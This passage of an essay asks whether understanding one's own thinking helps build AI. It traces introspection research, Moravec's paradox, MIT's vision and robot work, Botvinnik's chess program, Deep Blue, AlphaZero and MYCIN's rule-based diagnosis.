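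The method also does badly when reaching the goal requires first moving away from it. In a sliding-tile puzzle, a player often has to move tiles that are already in place to get the last one into position. A program that always reduces the most obvious difference will tend not to do this unless somebody has already ranked the differences cleverly.

The ideas outlasted the program. In 1971, researchers at the Stanford Research Institute built means–ends analysis into STRIPS, a program that planned the actions of the robot Shakey. *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)*, a page on an instructional design website, also credits the project with introducing "productions" as a way to specify models of thinking. A production is a rule for what the program does when a certain condition holds. Anderson (1993) wrote that Newell and Simon's conception of problem solving "continues to frame research"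 in psychology.

### The stocking experiment

The engineering student described what he was trying to do while he was doing it. People also explain their behaviour afterwards, and *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argues that these explanations are often guesses.

Nisbett and Wilson's best-known experiment was presented to passers-by in a shop as a consumer survey. The researchers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 people which pair was the best quality, and why. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but no one mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, nearly everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance. Nisbett and Wilson did not know exactly why position mattered, but suggested that shoppers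 may be in the habit of waiting to choose until they have seen everything.

If a programmer built an artificial shopper from these people's stated reasons, it would compare stockings for quality and have no preference among four identical pairs. It would lack their tendency to pick the last pair, because none of them reported it.

Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their choices by asking what would plausibly cause such a choice, much as an outsider would. In another of their experiments, which supports this idea, 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. This made no detectable difference to the emotional impact that readers reported, yet 86% of those who had read the description said that it had increased the impact. Readers who had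 not seen it predicted almost the same pattern of effects. Reading the description seems to have given people no better information about its influence on them.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged weaknesses in these studies. They had looked for situations in which people would be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than their subjects'. In the stocking study, some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Position may also have been just one of several influences, in which case a shopper who gave another reason could have been partly right.

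The philosophical paper *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the experiment tests the wrong thing. It argues that introspection should reveal the process of deciding, not the psychological causes of that process. A shopper might accurately describe examining each pair and judging the last one best, without knowing that the order affected her judgement. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it does not help someone who wants to write a program that simulates the shopper, because the program must also reproduce the effect of the order.

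### Ericsson and Simon's reply

Simon had relied on spoken reports for twenty years. He and the psychologist K. Anders Ericsson answered the critics in *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980), which proposed a theory of which reports to trust. Short-term memory holds the few things, perhaps four, that a person is attending to at a given moment, and someone who thinks aloud puts these into words. Anything that never enters short-term memory cannot appear in the report, and a person who is asked about it has to guess.

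They gave the example of a person multiplying 17 by 45 in her head. She might hold in mind the 7 she is multiplying by, the 3 she carries, the intermediate result 315 and the final answer 765, and she can report all of these. But if someone asks how she added 3 and 4, she has nothing to report, because the answer simply came to her. Recognising a familiar face is similar. It may take no more than a tenth of a second, and the features by which the brain identifies the face never enter short-term memory. People can therefore report the thoughts they attend to, but they do not observe the process that leads from one thought to the next.

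This is closer to Nisbett and Wilson's position than it first appears. They accepted that people know their plans, sensations, focus of attention and the intermediate results of their thinking. Ericsson and Simon replied that these are the contents of short-term memory. In their view, most of the failures came from asking people too late or about something they could not have observed. For example, each reader of *Rabbit, Run* had read only one version, so none could remember how the other version would have felt.

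The two sides also disagreed about a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. People had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. The solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum, and Maier gave a hint by setting a cord in motion as if by accident. Nisbett and Wilson emphasised that fewer than a third of the solvers mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. Ericsson and Simon pointed out that the people who found the answer in a single step did not remember the hint, but everyone who described more than one step mentioned it, which fits their theory. However, Maier also showed some people a useless hint before the real one, and all of them credited the useless hint, so people can evidently remember an event without knowing what effect it had.

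Reports made during a task have a much better record. In one study that Ericsson and Simon reviewed, people stated a sorting rule before placing each card. Their placements differed from what they had said in only 11 of 34,408 trials.

Critics also worried that talking might change the thinking. In *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, Ericsson and Simon (1998) distinguished between voicing thoughts and explaining them. Someone who multiplies 24 by 36 aloud produces fragments such as "carry the 2" and "seven twenty", and studies had found that this doesn't change the sequence of thoughts. When people have to explain themselves to a listener, they use more orderly methods that are easier to describe, and they usually perform better. This makes their reports poor evidence of how they normally think. A programmer may not mind, because she can make better use of an orderly method that works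 than of an accurate record of muddled thinking.

### A recent test of introspection

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) returned to the question of whether people know how they choose, in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Each participant made 100 choices between two options, such as homes to rent, that differed on nine attributes, including size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. A simple model of such a choice gives each option a value *V* by adding up its attributes:

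$$V = w_1a_1 + w_2a_2 + \dots + w_9a_9$$

Each *a* is the option's score on one attribute, and each *w* is the weight the person gives that attribute. The researchers worked out which weights best fit each person's choices, allowing for common shortcuts such as looking at only one attribute. They then compared these weights with the ones the person claimed to have used.

The average correlation (1 would mean perfect agreement) between claimed and fitted weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, well above the 0.44 that 147 decision scientists had predicted. It was 0.57 in a study of films. Other volunteers saw a participant's choices and earned money for working out the weights, but they were less accurate than the participant. The participants therefore seem to have had some knowledge that they did not get from watching their own choices.

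Participants were worse at identifying their whole method of choosing, including any short cuts. Between 35% and 47% got it right, compared with about 17% for random guessing. The conditions also favoured accurate reports, because the researchers had told participants in advance to notice how they chose and had given them the list of attributes and descriptions of the short cuts. About half the people in the studies of homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, although the correlations remained high when these people were excluded (0.75 and 0.82).

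These results are consistent with the stocking experiment. Morris and colleagues asked about attributes that people knew they were considering, whereas the shoppers did not realise that position was affecting them. In the first case, a programmer could put a person's reported weights straight into the formula and reproduce many of her choices. But the formula takes a score for kitchen quality as input, so the programmer would still need a way to judge a kitchen's quality by looking at it.

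### What people can put into words

GPS has the same gap. It starts by finding a difference between the present state and the goal. This is easy to program in logic, where a symbol either is an "or" or isn't. A robot tidying a room would have to recognise a sock under a chair and know that it doesn't belong there. People do this too quickly to notice any steps, so their reports don't include any that a programmer could copy.

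GPS counts against the proportionality claim, that AI advances in step with self-understanding. Listening to people think aloud gave Newell, Shaw and Simon a method that worked and later programs kept. But the method covered only slow, step-by-step reasoning that people can put into words, and it brought little progress on the abilities such reasoning depends on. GPS doesn't show whether *full* self-understanding would be enough, because nobody in the experiments had it.

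Practice makes self-reports less complete. Ericsson and Simon compared a well-practised skill to a compiled computer program, which has been translated in advance into a faster form. The skill runs perhaps ten times as fast, but its intermediate steps no longer pass through short-term memory, so a beginner may be able to describe steps that an expert cannot. Experts who think aloud still report planning, weighing up alternatives and reasoning about them, but they cannot report how they recognised at a glance which alternatives were worth considering.

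## Calculus before building blocks: misjudging which abilities are simple

If practice makes a skill harder to describe, the hardest to describe should be those everyone has practised since infancy, such as seeing a toy and picking it up. These skills also feel the simplest. *Why People Think Computers Can't* (Minsky, 1982) points out that AI programs mastered adult subjects before childish ones. A program could do college calculus in 1961, but a robot could not see and stack children's building blocks until around 1970.

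James Slagle wrote the calculus program, which got an A on an exam at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It did integration, which means finding a formula from its rate of change. For example, to integrate $3x^2 + \cos x$, one rule splits the sum into two problems and another moves the 3 outside the first. A table of standard results then gives $x^3/3$ and $\sin x$, so the answer is $x^3 + \sin x$. Slagle's program needed only about a hundred facts. Most were simple rules like these, and others helped it estimate which of two problems would be easier.

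According to slides from a 2019 MIT course, the program's solutions on 84 problems were typically about three levels deep, and on average only one rule applied to any given expression. Integration is hard for students to learn, but a program that already has the rules rarely faces a difficult choice. Minsky concluded that what an expert knows can be small and simple even if it was very hard to discover. Galileo saw the need for calculus but could not invent it, and any good student can now learn it.

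For comparison, Minsky cited Terry Winograd's program of around 1970, which followed English instructions to move blocks and needed roughly a thousand pieces of knowledge. The two numbers do not fairly compare calculus with blocks. Some of Winograd's thousand concerned words and grammar, which Slagle's program did not need, but Winograd's blocks existed only inside the computer, so his program never had to see or grasp one. MIT CSAIL's *Various MIT AI Lab Research (AI Film #4)* shows a real arm moving toy blocks in one scene and Winograd's program on a screen in the next. MIT's attempts to make a computer see are better evidence of the difficulty.

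### The summer of 1966

On 7 July 1966, Minsky's colleague Seymour Papert assigned MIT's summer workers to build "a significant part of a visual system". *The Summer Vision Project* (Papert, 1966) describes programs that would divide a camera picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", then describe each region and name the objects by matching them against a list of known ones. The goal for July was to handle balls, bricks and cylinders that did not overlap, against a plain background. In August the group would move on to objects with complicated surfaces, such as a cigarette packet with writing on it, and then to objects such as tools and cups. Papert divided the work into ten parts and named eleven people to do it.

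Papert asked for only part of a system, though in a popular version of this story MIT asked undergraduates to solve computer vision in one summer. Turk (2016), in *50 years of computer vision*, recalls Minsky telling a class that the group had not been so naive and had a specific, limited project in mind. Papert's wording supports Minsky's account. Even so, it was very optimistic to aim for a program that could name tools and cups by September.

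Papert's description of a cylinder suggests why the plan looked reasonable. One visible face is smooth and convex. The other has four sides: a straight line, an outward curve, another straight line and an inward curve, with opposite sides parallel. Anyone can work this out by looking at a tin can. But the description starts from the can's outline, and people don't know how they get an outline from the light reaching their eyes.

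Minsky and Papert (1969) wrote in *1968–1969 Progress Report* that past attempts to analyse scenes by computer had, with very few exceptions, been "rather fruitless", and that even finding the edges of objects was "still a problem". A person looking at one of their test scenes just sees three white cubes under a lamp. When the computer measured brightness along lines across the picture, it found sudden changes at the outer edges of the cubes, but also at a highlight, at the reflection of one cube in another, at a crack between two cubes, at a spot of dirt and at the edges of shadows.

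Most earlier programs had worked in stages. They cleaned up the picture, looked for edges, grouped the edges into objects and then identified the objects. Mistakes in each stage carried over to the next. Often a program had to identify an object before it could determine whether a line was an edge, but identification came last. Minsky and Papert decided that programs had to use knowledge about objects when looking for edges.

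The same report describes a program by Joel Moses that found an error in a published table of integrals. The table's compiler had been unable to verify the faulty formula by hand. By early 1970, the group had a chain of vision programs that recognised wedges, pyramids and rectangular blocks, which was close to the goal set for July 1966.

In 1968 Minsky and Papert expected that by 1969 they could show a computer a structure made of children's blocks and have it build a copy. A computer had done this by March 1971, when *What's What* (Winston, 1971) outlined the programs involved. The forecast for toy blocks was a year or two too early, but recognising everyday objects reliably took decades.

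### What it takes to stack blocks

Minsky described the work on the block-building robot in a short essay, *Easy Things Are Hard*. It took him, Papert and their students several years and hundreds of small programs. One of the problems was to stop the robot reusing blocks that were already in the tower. If a program's only instruction is to find a block and put it on top, it may pick the block that is holding up all the others. To avoid this, the robot has to do at least the following:

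1. It finds the blocks in the camera picture and distinguishes them from shadows and from its own hand.
2. It keeps a record of the blocks it has used, and matches that record to what it sees even when its hand hides part of the tower.
3. It chooses a block that is not in the record, unless it has a good reason to take one back, such as having put it in the wrong place.
4. It plans an order of building in which the tower stays up at every step. A program by Manuel Blum and Arnold Griffith found that some structures cannot be built from the bottom up with one hand.
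5. It moves its hand to the chosen block and back without hitting anything.
6. It checks by sight and touch that the block is where it should be, and corrects any mistake.

An adult stacking blocks notices almost none of this. Building the robot led Minsky to the remark Mitchell quotes, that we are least aware of what our minds do best. In his 1982 essay he compared the conscious mind to the head of a large company, who sees only summaries of other people's work. He also suspected that the mind has thousands of "censors", which suppress bad ideas before we become aware of them. This would explain why it never occurs to anyone building a tower to use its bottom block as the next one. The censors are speculation, but the robot is good evidence that people leave out essential steps when they describe an easy task.

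People can easily state the rule against reusing blocks once they have watched a robot break it. Minsky said that such experience gave him more ideas about the mind than anything he had learned from psychology. The progress report has a similar example. A person can put something on a table, turn around, and reach back with closed eyes to within an inch or two of it. Minsky and Papert knew of no serious theory of how the nervous system does this, and hoped that robotics would suggest one. Much of the self-understanding that the necessity claim requires therefore came, at MIT, from trying to build machines.

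### Moravec's evolutionary explanation

This pattern is now called Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1988 that computers could match adults at intelligence tests or draughts far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at perception and movement. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) recalled that the best robots of the early 1970s took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed. By 1991 his university had two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but a machine that could find and move ordinary chess pieces was still complex and unreliable.

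Moravec thought the reason was evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving, so large parts of the brain became very efficient at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and we are not very good at it. We fail to appreciate our skill at seeing because all other people and most animals have it too.

In this explanation, computing power matters as well as self-knowledge. Moravec compared the retina's edge- and motion-detecting circuits with computer programs that do similar work. He estimated that matching a retina would take a billion calculations a second, which was the speed of a leading supercomputer. No computer of 1966 was nearly that fast.

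Minsky and Papert had seen less need for speed. In their programs the later stages of analysis took about as long as the early ones, so faster hardware for the early stages would not have saved much time. They also thought scientists understood the retina much less than people believed. The MIT group probably lacked both a good method and a computer that could have run it quickly.

### Is the pattern real?

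The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that nobody has ever tested Moravec's paradox. A proper test would take a broad sample of tasks and compare how hard each is for people and for AI. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in January 2026, he gives examples of all four combinations:

| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright a picture is; noughts and crosses | Playing football |
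| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting hit songs; reading undeciphered scripts |

Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both humans and machines, because there is nothing left to do, or to tasks that are hard for both, because they make no progress. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, which fits Moravec's paradox. The blog post *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* likewise attributes the paradox to people's habit of judging by the examples that come to mind most easily.

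The brightness example also counts against the self-knowledge argument, because it shows that an ability we cannot explain can still be easy to program. People do not know how they judge the brightness of a picture, but a programmer can average its pixel values.

Narayanan doubts the evolutionary explanation as well. He suggests that reasoning may depend on much older abilities and may not be a separate skill. Early reasoning programs worked well only in narrow areas with complete rules, such as chess. For example, Eugene Charniak's CARPS, a program in the MIT progress report, could read a textbook problem about two trains and calculate how fast they were moving apart. It handled the calculus easily, but it could not solve a problem about a ladder sliding down a wall because it lacked the fact that the foot of the ladder moves along the ground, which most adults would not think to mention.

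These objections are a good reason not to use Moravec's paradox to predict what AI will do next, but researchers at MIT did seriously underestimate how hard vision is.

### Knowing that a task is hard

Poor self-knowledge probably affected what researchers worked on as well as their forecasts. Newell (1982) writes in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* that the study of problem-solving split off from the study of recognition between 1955 and 1965, and that robotics brought the two back together over the next decade. If seeing had felt as difficult as calculus, AI researchers might have started on it sooner and allowed more time for it.

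*Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”*, a response to Mitchell's 2021 paper, accepts that the paradox helps to explain the early failures in computer vision but says that modern researchers have already learned the lesson. Minsky's laboratory had learned it by 1972, when its *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report* said that toy blocks and children's stories suited its research better than puzzles and games.

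Computers took another forty years to become good at recognising objects. They did so through neural networks, whose late success Mitchell recounts, and nobody had to write down first how people see. Ignorance of our own minds can explain why researchers expected vision to be easy. But more self-knowledge would not necessarily have given them the missing programs, because they could have known that vision was complicated without knowing how to program it.

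By 2026 people no longer cited vision as an example of Moravec's paradox. Driverless cars were on public roads, and Narayanan considered them much safer than human drivers. Robotics had become the usual example. In January 2026 Narayanan still counted football among the tasks that are hard for AI, and household robots that fold clothes and load dishwashers were still to come. He warned against assuming such tasks would stay hard, since a breakthrough could come as suddenly as it had in vision.

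## Botvinnik's chess program: a world champion tries to encode his own thinking

Chess has complete rules, and a program can play it without a camera or an arm, so it avoids the difficulties that held up the robots at MIT. Its best players also spend years examining how they choose their moves. If self-knowledge makes AI easier, Mikhail Botvinnik, a world champion and an engineer, should have had an advantage in building a chess program. According to *Mikhail Botvinnik*, a biography from the international chess federation (FIDE), he held the title for most of the years from 1948 to 1963 and had defended a thesis in electrical engineering.

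Botvinnik had the idea of a computer grandmaster in 1958 and was still working on one in the 1990s, when he was over 80. His programmer Boris Stilman, quoted in Chessprogramming wiki's *Pioneer*, recalled that when the project ran into trouble, Botvinnik would insist that a computer could do whatever a human master could. According to Stilman, Botvinnik believed that all masters intuitively use one general algorithm, or a few. Botvinnik's team set out to discover it and write it down. His belief is the first premise of the self-knowledge argument applied to chess, with the added hope that a master can work out his own procedure.

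### Paths, zones and a narrow search

A chess position typically has about 30 legal moves, so a program that tries everything for three moves on each side must examine about 729 million sequences. A master looks at very few of them. Botvinnik tried to work out from the geometry of the board which moves could matter.

His basic unit was the trajectory, a path by which a piece can reach a target. Suppose a king on f6 wants to get to h1. For every square *x*, the program adds the number of moves the king needs to reach *x* to the number it would then need to reach h1. The direct journey takes five moves, so *x* lies on a shortest path exactly when

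$$d(\text{f6}, x) + d(x, \text{h1}) = 5$$

Botvinnik then combined trajectories into zones. Stilman, in *A Linguistic Geometry for 3D Strategic Planning*, gives an example that works like this:

1. An attacking piece has a path of four steps to an enemy piece that it wants to capture.
2. Two defenders can each get to a square from which they could take the attacker just before it arrives.
3. A second attacker can guard the square where one of those defenders would have to wait.
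4. A third defender can guard the same square in reply.

The program ignored pieces that could not arrive in time to affect the outcome. It searched only moves that belonged to a zone, aiming to win material within a set number of moves. It therefore followed long lines of play with few alternatives. Stilman reports a branching factor close to 1, meaning the program considered little more than one move per position on average.

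Botvinnik's program, which his team named Pioneer in 1977, solved problems including a famous ending by the composer Richard Réti. White's king seems too far away to catch Black's pawn or help its own. White draws by moving the king diagonally, which brings it closer to both pawns at once, and Black does not have time to deal with both threats. Pioneer found this solution by analyzing only 28 positions.

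### A program that never played in public

The organisers of the 1977 world computer championship invited Pioneer to Toronto, but it never played a complete public game. Botvinnik published its analyses of selected positions instead. In an interview from the 1980s, which a participant posted in an online debate between Ilan Vardi and other chess enthusiasts, he said that the program was about 60,000 lines long and full of errors, and that the mathematicians who wrote it did not play chess. They had a weak computer for 16 hours a week. A single analysis could take six or seven hours, so after fixing a mistake they might wait a week to test the program again.

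Two of the last programmers of Botvinnik's program, Reznitsky and Chudakoff (1990), reported that it was still too slow for tournaments. It could take several hours to analyze a position, and it failed on some positions, especially endgames. They also said that it usually found the strongest move, and did so as a human would, by identifying what mattered in the position and setting suitable subgoals.

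An incident in 1982 gives reason to doubt that the team had captured Botvinnik's thinking. Ken Thompson, who had built a rival machine called Belle, visited them in Moscow with the journalist Frederic Friedel. Thompson showed the team a position in which the future champion Alexander Alekhine had sacrificed his queen and forced checkmate. As Friedel (2020) tells it, he had quietly removed a white pawn from h2, which turned the sacrifice into a losing blunder. Botvinnik noticed, but his programmers worked through their method with pencil and paper and announced that Pioneer would certainly find the sacrifice in under two minutes.

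Friedel was writing nearly forty years later, and the test was of the programmers, not the program. Even so, Botvinnik saw at once that the missing pawn completely changed the position, and the method he had taught his team did not help them see this.

### Berliner's critique

In 1993 Botvinnik published his latest program's analyses of three more positions. Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence chess champion who built chess programs at Carnegie Mellon University, accused him in *Playing Computer Chess in the Human Style* of selecting and tidying up results.

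One of the positions came from a 1989 game between Kasparov and Zoltán Ribli. The program's main line for White led to this position, with Black to move. Capital letters are White's pieces and lowercase letters are Black's (K is a king, Q a queen, R a rook and P a pawn).

```
8   . . . R r . k .
7   . . . . Q p p p
6   p . . . p . . .
5   . q . . . . . .
4   . . . . . . . .
3   . . . . . . P .
2   P . . . P K . P
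1   . . . . . . . .
```

    a b c d e f g h
```

Botvinnik's published analysis stopped here with the verdict that White had at least a draw. But Black can move his queen from b5 to b6, where it attacks the king on f2 and the rook on d8 together. White has to save his king, and Black then wins the rook. The journal added a footnote blaming an error in the part of the program that handled such double attacks.

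Berliner's own program, B* Hitech, found that White could win by pushing his pawn from a2 to a4 one move earlier, while the white queen was still on d6. The pawn attacks the black queen. If the queen takes it, she can no longer reach b6, and White can safely play his queen to e7. Black also had an earlier alternative that Botvinnik's program had not considered. The computer scientist Feng-hsiung Hsu pointed out that the longest line runs to 31 individual moves, during which White's king escapes a series of checks by moving across the board. According to Hsu, the fast-search machine he had helped to build found the whole line in tournament time.

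Berliner made his central point with a different position, a bishop ending in which Black gives up a pawn and still wins. An extra black pawn on h7 would spoil the win, because White could gain time by attacking it. Berliner estimated that a program would need 20 pages of code to judge this position correctly by knowledge alone, but that searching about 20 more positions would probably settle it. There are thousands of such cases, and each would need its own code. These figures were guesses, but the Kasparov–Ribli position illustrates his point. There, a general rule about double attacks might have helped, but looking one move further would have exposed the mistake.

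Berliner was a competitor, and he complained that people who funded research took Botvinnik's claims seriously. But he was building a human-style program himself, and he called Botvinnik's 1970 book, *Computers, Chess and Long-Range Planning*, "magnificent" for expressing in exact terms things that top players see in a flash. He said the book had influenced several of his own programs. He rejected the idea that a plan could replace search, because he thought a program needed search to find out what could go wrong with its plans.

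### Was Pioneer given a fair chance?

When Vardi declared Botvinnik's plan "completely refuted", other participants in the debate defended him. One argued that nobody had run his method on the fast machines his rivals used. The objection is reasonable, because unfinished software on a slow computer is poor evidence about the ideas behind it. But Berliner reports that before the 1989 world computer championship in Edmonton, Botvinnik turned down an offer of a machine 100 times as fast as his own and two weeks to prepare, with all expenses paid.

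Botvinnik's partial insight into his own thinking had practical value, but it did not give him a program that could play chess. A commercial chess computer, the Novag Constellation, adapted his way of generating moves. Stilman says that a similar model scheduled the maintenance of power equipment across the Soviet Union. He later developed its networks of paths into a general theory, which *Winning strategies for robotic wars* applies to military problems.

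### Faster search, with grandmasters' help

The programs that overtook human players searched far more positions than any person could. They used alpha-beta, a more efficient form of minimax search that stops examining a move as soon as one reply shows it to be worse than a move already found. According to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*, by 1980 Belle's special circuits let it examine 160,000 positions a second. In 1982 this $17,000 machine beat a program running on a $10 million supercomputer.

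Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, recalled wanting to see what would happen if a machine like Belle ran a thousand times faster. His team's machine, Deep Blue, came close, averaging 126 million positions a second in the 1997 match against Kasparov, nearly 800 times Belle's speed (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001, *Deep Blue*). The usual figure of 200 million applies to quiet positions. In three minutes, Deep Blue could examine every line to a depth of about 12 individual moves, and it followed forcing lines much further.

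Deep Blue also contained a great deal of human chess knowledge. To score a position, it added up values for about 8,000 features, most of which its makers had created or adjusted by hand. One feature concerned rooks, which are usually stronger on a column without pawns in the way. A pawn that may soon capture diagonally can open its column by leaving it, so Deep Blue gave the rook behind the pawn about half credit in advance. Campbell and colleagues say this feature was critically important in the second game against Kasparov.

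Deep Blue's opening moves came from human experts too. Grandmaster Joel Benjamin and three others prepared a book of about 4,000 positions. Outside the book, Deep Blue gave a bonus to moves that had done well in a collection of 700,000 grandmaster games. After losing to Kasparov in 1996, the team decided that the machine's search was good enough and spent most of the next year improving how it scored positions.

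Deep Blue is good evidence that human knowledge can help, but most of the knowledge it used was about chess rather than thinking. A grandmaster could explain why a rook was well placed without knowing how he had noticed it. The team also didn't need a complete account from him in advance. Benjamin played test games against the machine, and the team learned from its mistakes what was missing, much as Minsky had with the block-stacking robot.

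### AlphaZero learns what to look at

Twenty years after Kasparov's defeat, the AI company DeepMind built a program without this human chess knowledge. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave AlphaZero only the rules of the game and let it play against itself. At its centre is a neural network, *f*, whose weights, *θ*, start out random. Given a position *s*, the network produces two things:

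$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

Here **p** gives a probability for each possible move, and *v* is a forecast of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Training repeats the following steps:

1. AlphaZero explores possible continuations from the current position. It favours moves that the network considers likely, that have led to good forecasts and that it has not yet explored much. This produces a new set of move probabilities, **π**.
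2. It chooses a move using **π**, then does the same for the other side, until the game ends with a result *z*.
3. It adjusts the network's weights to reduce the following quantity:

$$(z-v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is large when the network's forecast was wrong. The second is large when the network gave low probability to moves the search ranked highly. The third discourages very large weights. Searching usually gives better moves than the network's first guess, so the network improves by learning to match the search's results, and the next search then starts from better guesses.

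AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion program of the older kind, after four hours of training. The training took a lot of computing power, including 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games it learned from. In 100 games against Stockfish, the fully trained version won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

| Program | Positions per second | Source of its judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Belle (1980) | 160,000 | Its makers |
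| Deep Blue (1997) | 126 million | Its makers and grandmasters |
| Stockfish (in the 2017 match) | 70 million | Its makers, with some automatic tuning |
| AlphaZero (2017) | 80,000 | Games against itself |

AlphaZero examined positions at half the speed of Belle. Silver and colleagues called its selective search "arguably" more human-like. Botvinnik was right that a program can win by choosing well which moves to consider, even against one that considers almost a thousand times as many, but no one had to explain to AlphaZero how to choose them.

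Later networks can play well without an explicit search. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) analyses a network with 270 million weights that plays standard chess at grandmaster level. Its play drops closer to amateur level in Chess960, where the pieces start in a shuffled order, so much of its skill seems to depend on familiar kinds of position. Berliner doubted that programmers could write enough knowledge to replace search. This network contains a great deal of such knowledge, but all of its weights came from training rather than from programmers.

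### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which programs learn from the results of their actions), argued from such cases that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge into programs. This is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then levels off. He argued that the breakthrough eventually comes from search and learning, which can use ever cheaper computation. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and he concluded that "building in how we think we think does not work in the long run".

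Sutton's phrase "how we think we think" describes partial self-insight, and his examples are strong evidence against the proportionality claim. Like GPS, they don't test the sufficiency claim. Sutton also thought the contents of minds were "irredeemably complex", a view that resembles von Neumann's conjecture about the brain.

Michael Nielsen, a writer on science and technology, replied that Sutton had simplified the history of chess. Deep Blue combined massive search with expert knowledge, and Nielsen guessed that it would have easily beaten anything like AlphaZero that people could have built in 1997. A method that wins "ultimately" may be the wrong one for the next ten years. This is a good objection to using Sutton's essay as a guide to what to build now, but it is consistent with Sutton's account, because he accepts that human knowledge helps in the short term.

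Nielsen also quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who says that some physics problems are nearly hopeless for standard deep learning unless researchers build in the relevant symmetries. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed, and suggested that the bitter lesson applies more where knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. These examples limit Sutton's claim but give little support to the self-knowledge argument, because the symmetries are facts about physics, and people find it hard to express what they know about their own thinking.

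Sutton has since turned the same criticism on language models, which learn mainly from text that people have written. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* summarises his view that they are a dead end because they cannot learn on the job. He repeated this view in a lecture at MIT, reported by The Tech (2026), and has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. The models he criticises have kept improving, and one of them settled the Erdős problem that Mitchell discussed. But learning from what people have written is different from programming a theory of how they think, so the models' success does little to support Botvinnik's approach.

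### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero's network contained some ideas that human players already knew. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes earlier research that found a representation of the "bishop pair", the advantage of having both bishops, although the program had not been trained on human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for ideas that human players did not already have.

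They represented each idea as a pattern of activity in the network, and searched for the simplest patterns that could account for AlphaZero's plans. They kept the patterns that contained information absent from human games and helped another AI program choose moves. Then they picked positions that illustrated each idea. In one, most players would capture a pawn on the right of the board with a rook, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to begin moving its pieces to the left.

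Four leading grandmasters tried to solve such positions, studied AlphaZero's choices and then tried new positions. All four agreed with AlphaZero more often afterwards. The sample was tiny, and agreeing with AlphaZero more often doesn't necessarily mean winning more games. The evidence from Go is broader. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that human play improved after people saw the unconventional moves of DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo.

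Schut and colleagues relied on the grandmasters to work out the pattern from examples, which is also how people learn to recognise a face. The researchers therefore did not have to put AlphaZero's ideas into words.

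## Expert systems: when specialists could not say what they knew

From 1965, Edward Feigenbaum and his colleagues at Stanford University worked on programs that used other people's expertise, whereas Botvinnik had tried to put his own into a program. An expert system gives advice in one narrow field, such as blood infections, by applying rules that its builders got mostly from specialists.

The approach was a reaction against general methods such as GPS's. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (1977) argued that a program's power comes mainly from the knowledge it contains about its subject and only slightly from how it reasons. He thought the same was true of people, since a chess master is unlikely to also be an expert algebraist. On this view, the way to build a capable program was to find a specialist and write down what he knew.

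### How MYCIN reached a diagnosis

MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, advised doctors on serious infections and the drugs to treat them. Doctors often have to start treatment before a laboratory has identified the organism, so MYCIN worked from clues. It had about 500 rules, and a typical one appears in van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System*:

- **If** the organism is gram-negative (a result of a staining test), rod-shaped and anaerobic (able to grow without oxygen),
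- **then** there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*.

The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Facts about the patient have certainty factors too. Suppose the laboratory is sure of the stain (1.0) but less sure of the shape (0.9) and of the response to oxygen (0.8). All three conditions have to hold, so MYCIN takes the lowest of these numbers and multiplies it by the rule's own:

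$$0.6 \times \min(1.0,\ 0.9,\ 0.8) = 0.48$$

If another rule adds support of 0.4 for the same organism, MYCIN applies it to the doubt that remains:

$$0.48 + 0.4 \times (1 - 0.48) \approx 0.69$$

MYCIN worked backwards through its rules from a question. To identify an organism, it collected every rule with a conclusion about identity. If one of those rules required the organism to be anaerobic and this had not yet been established, MYCIN made it a subgoal and looked for other rules that could settle it. If they gave no answer, it asked the doctor, and if the doctor didn't know, it ignored the rule that required the fact. In a sample consultation about a 55-year-old man, it asked dozens of questions, listed four possible organisms and recommended one drug that would treat them all.

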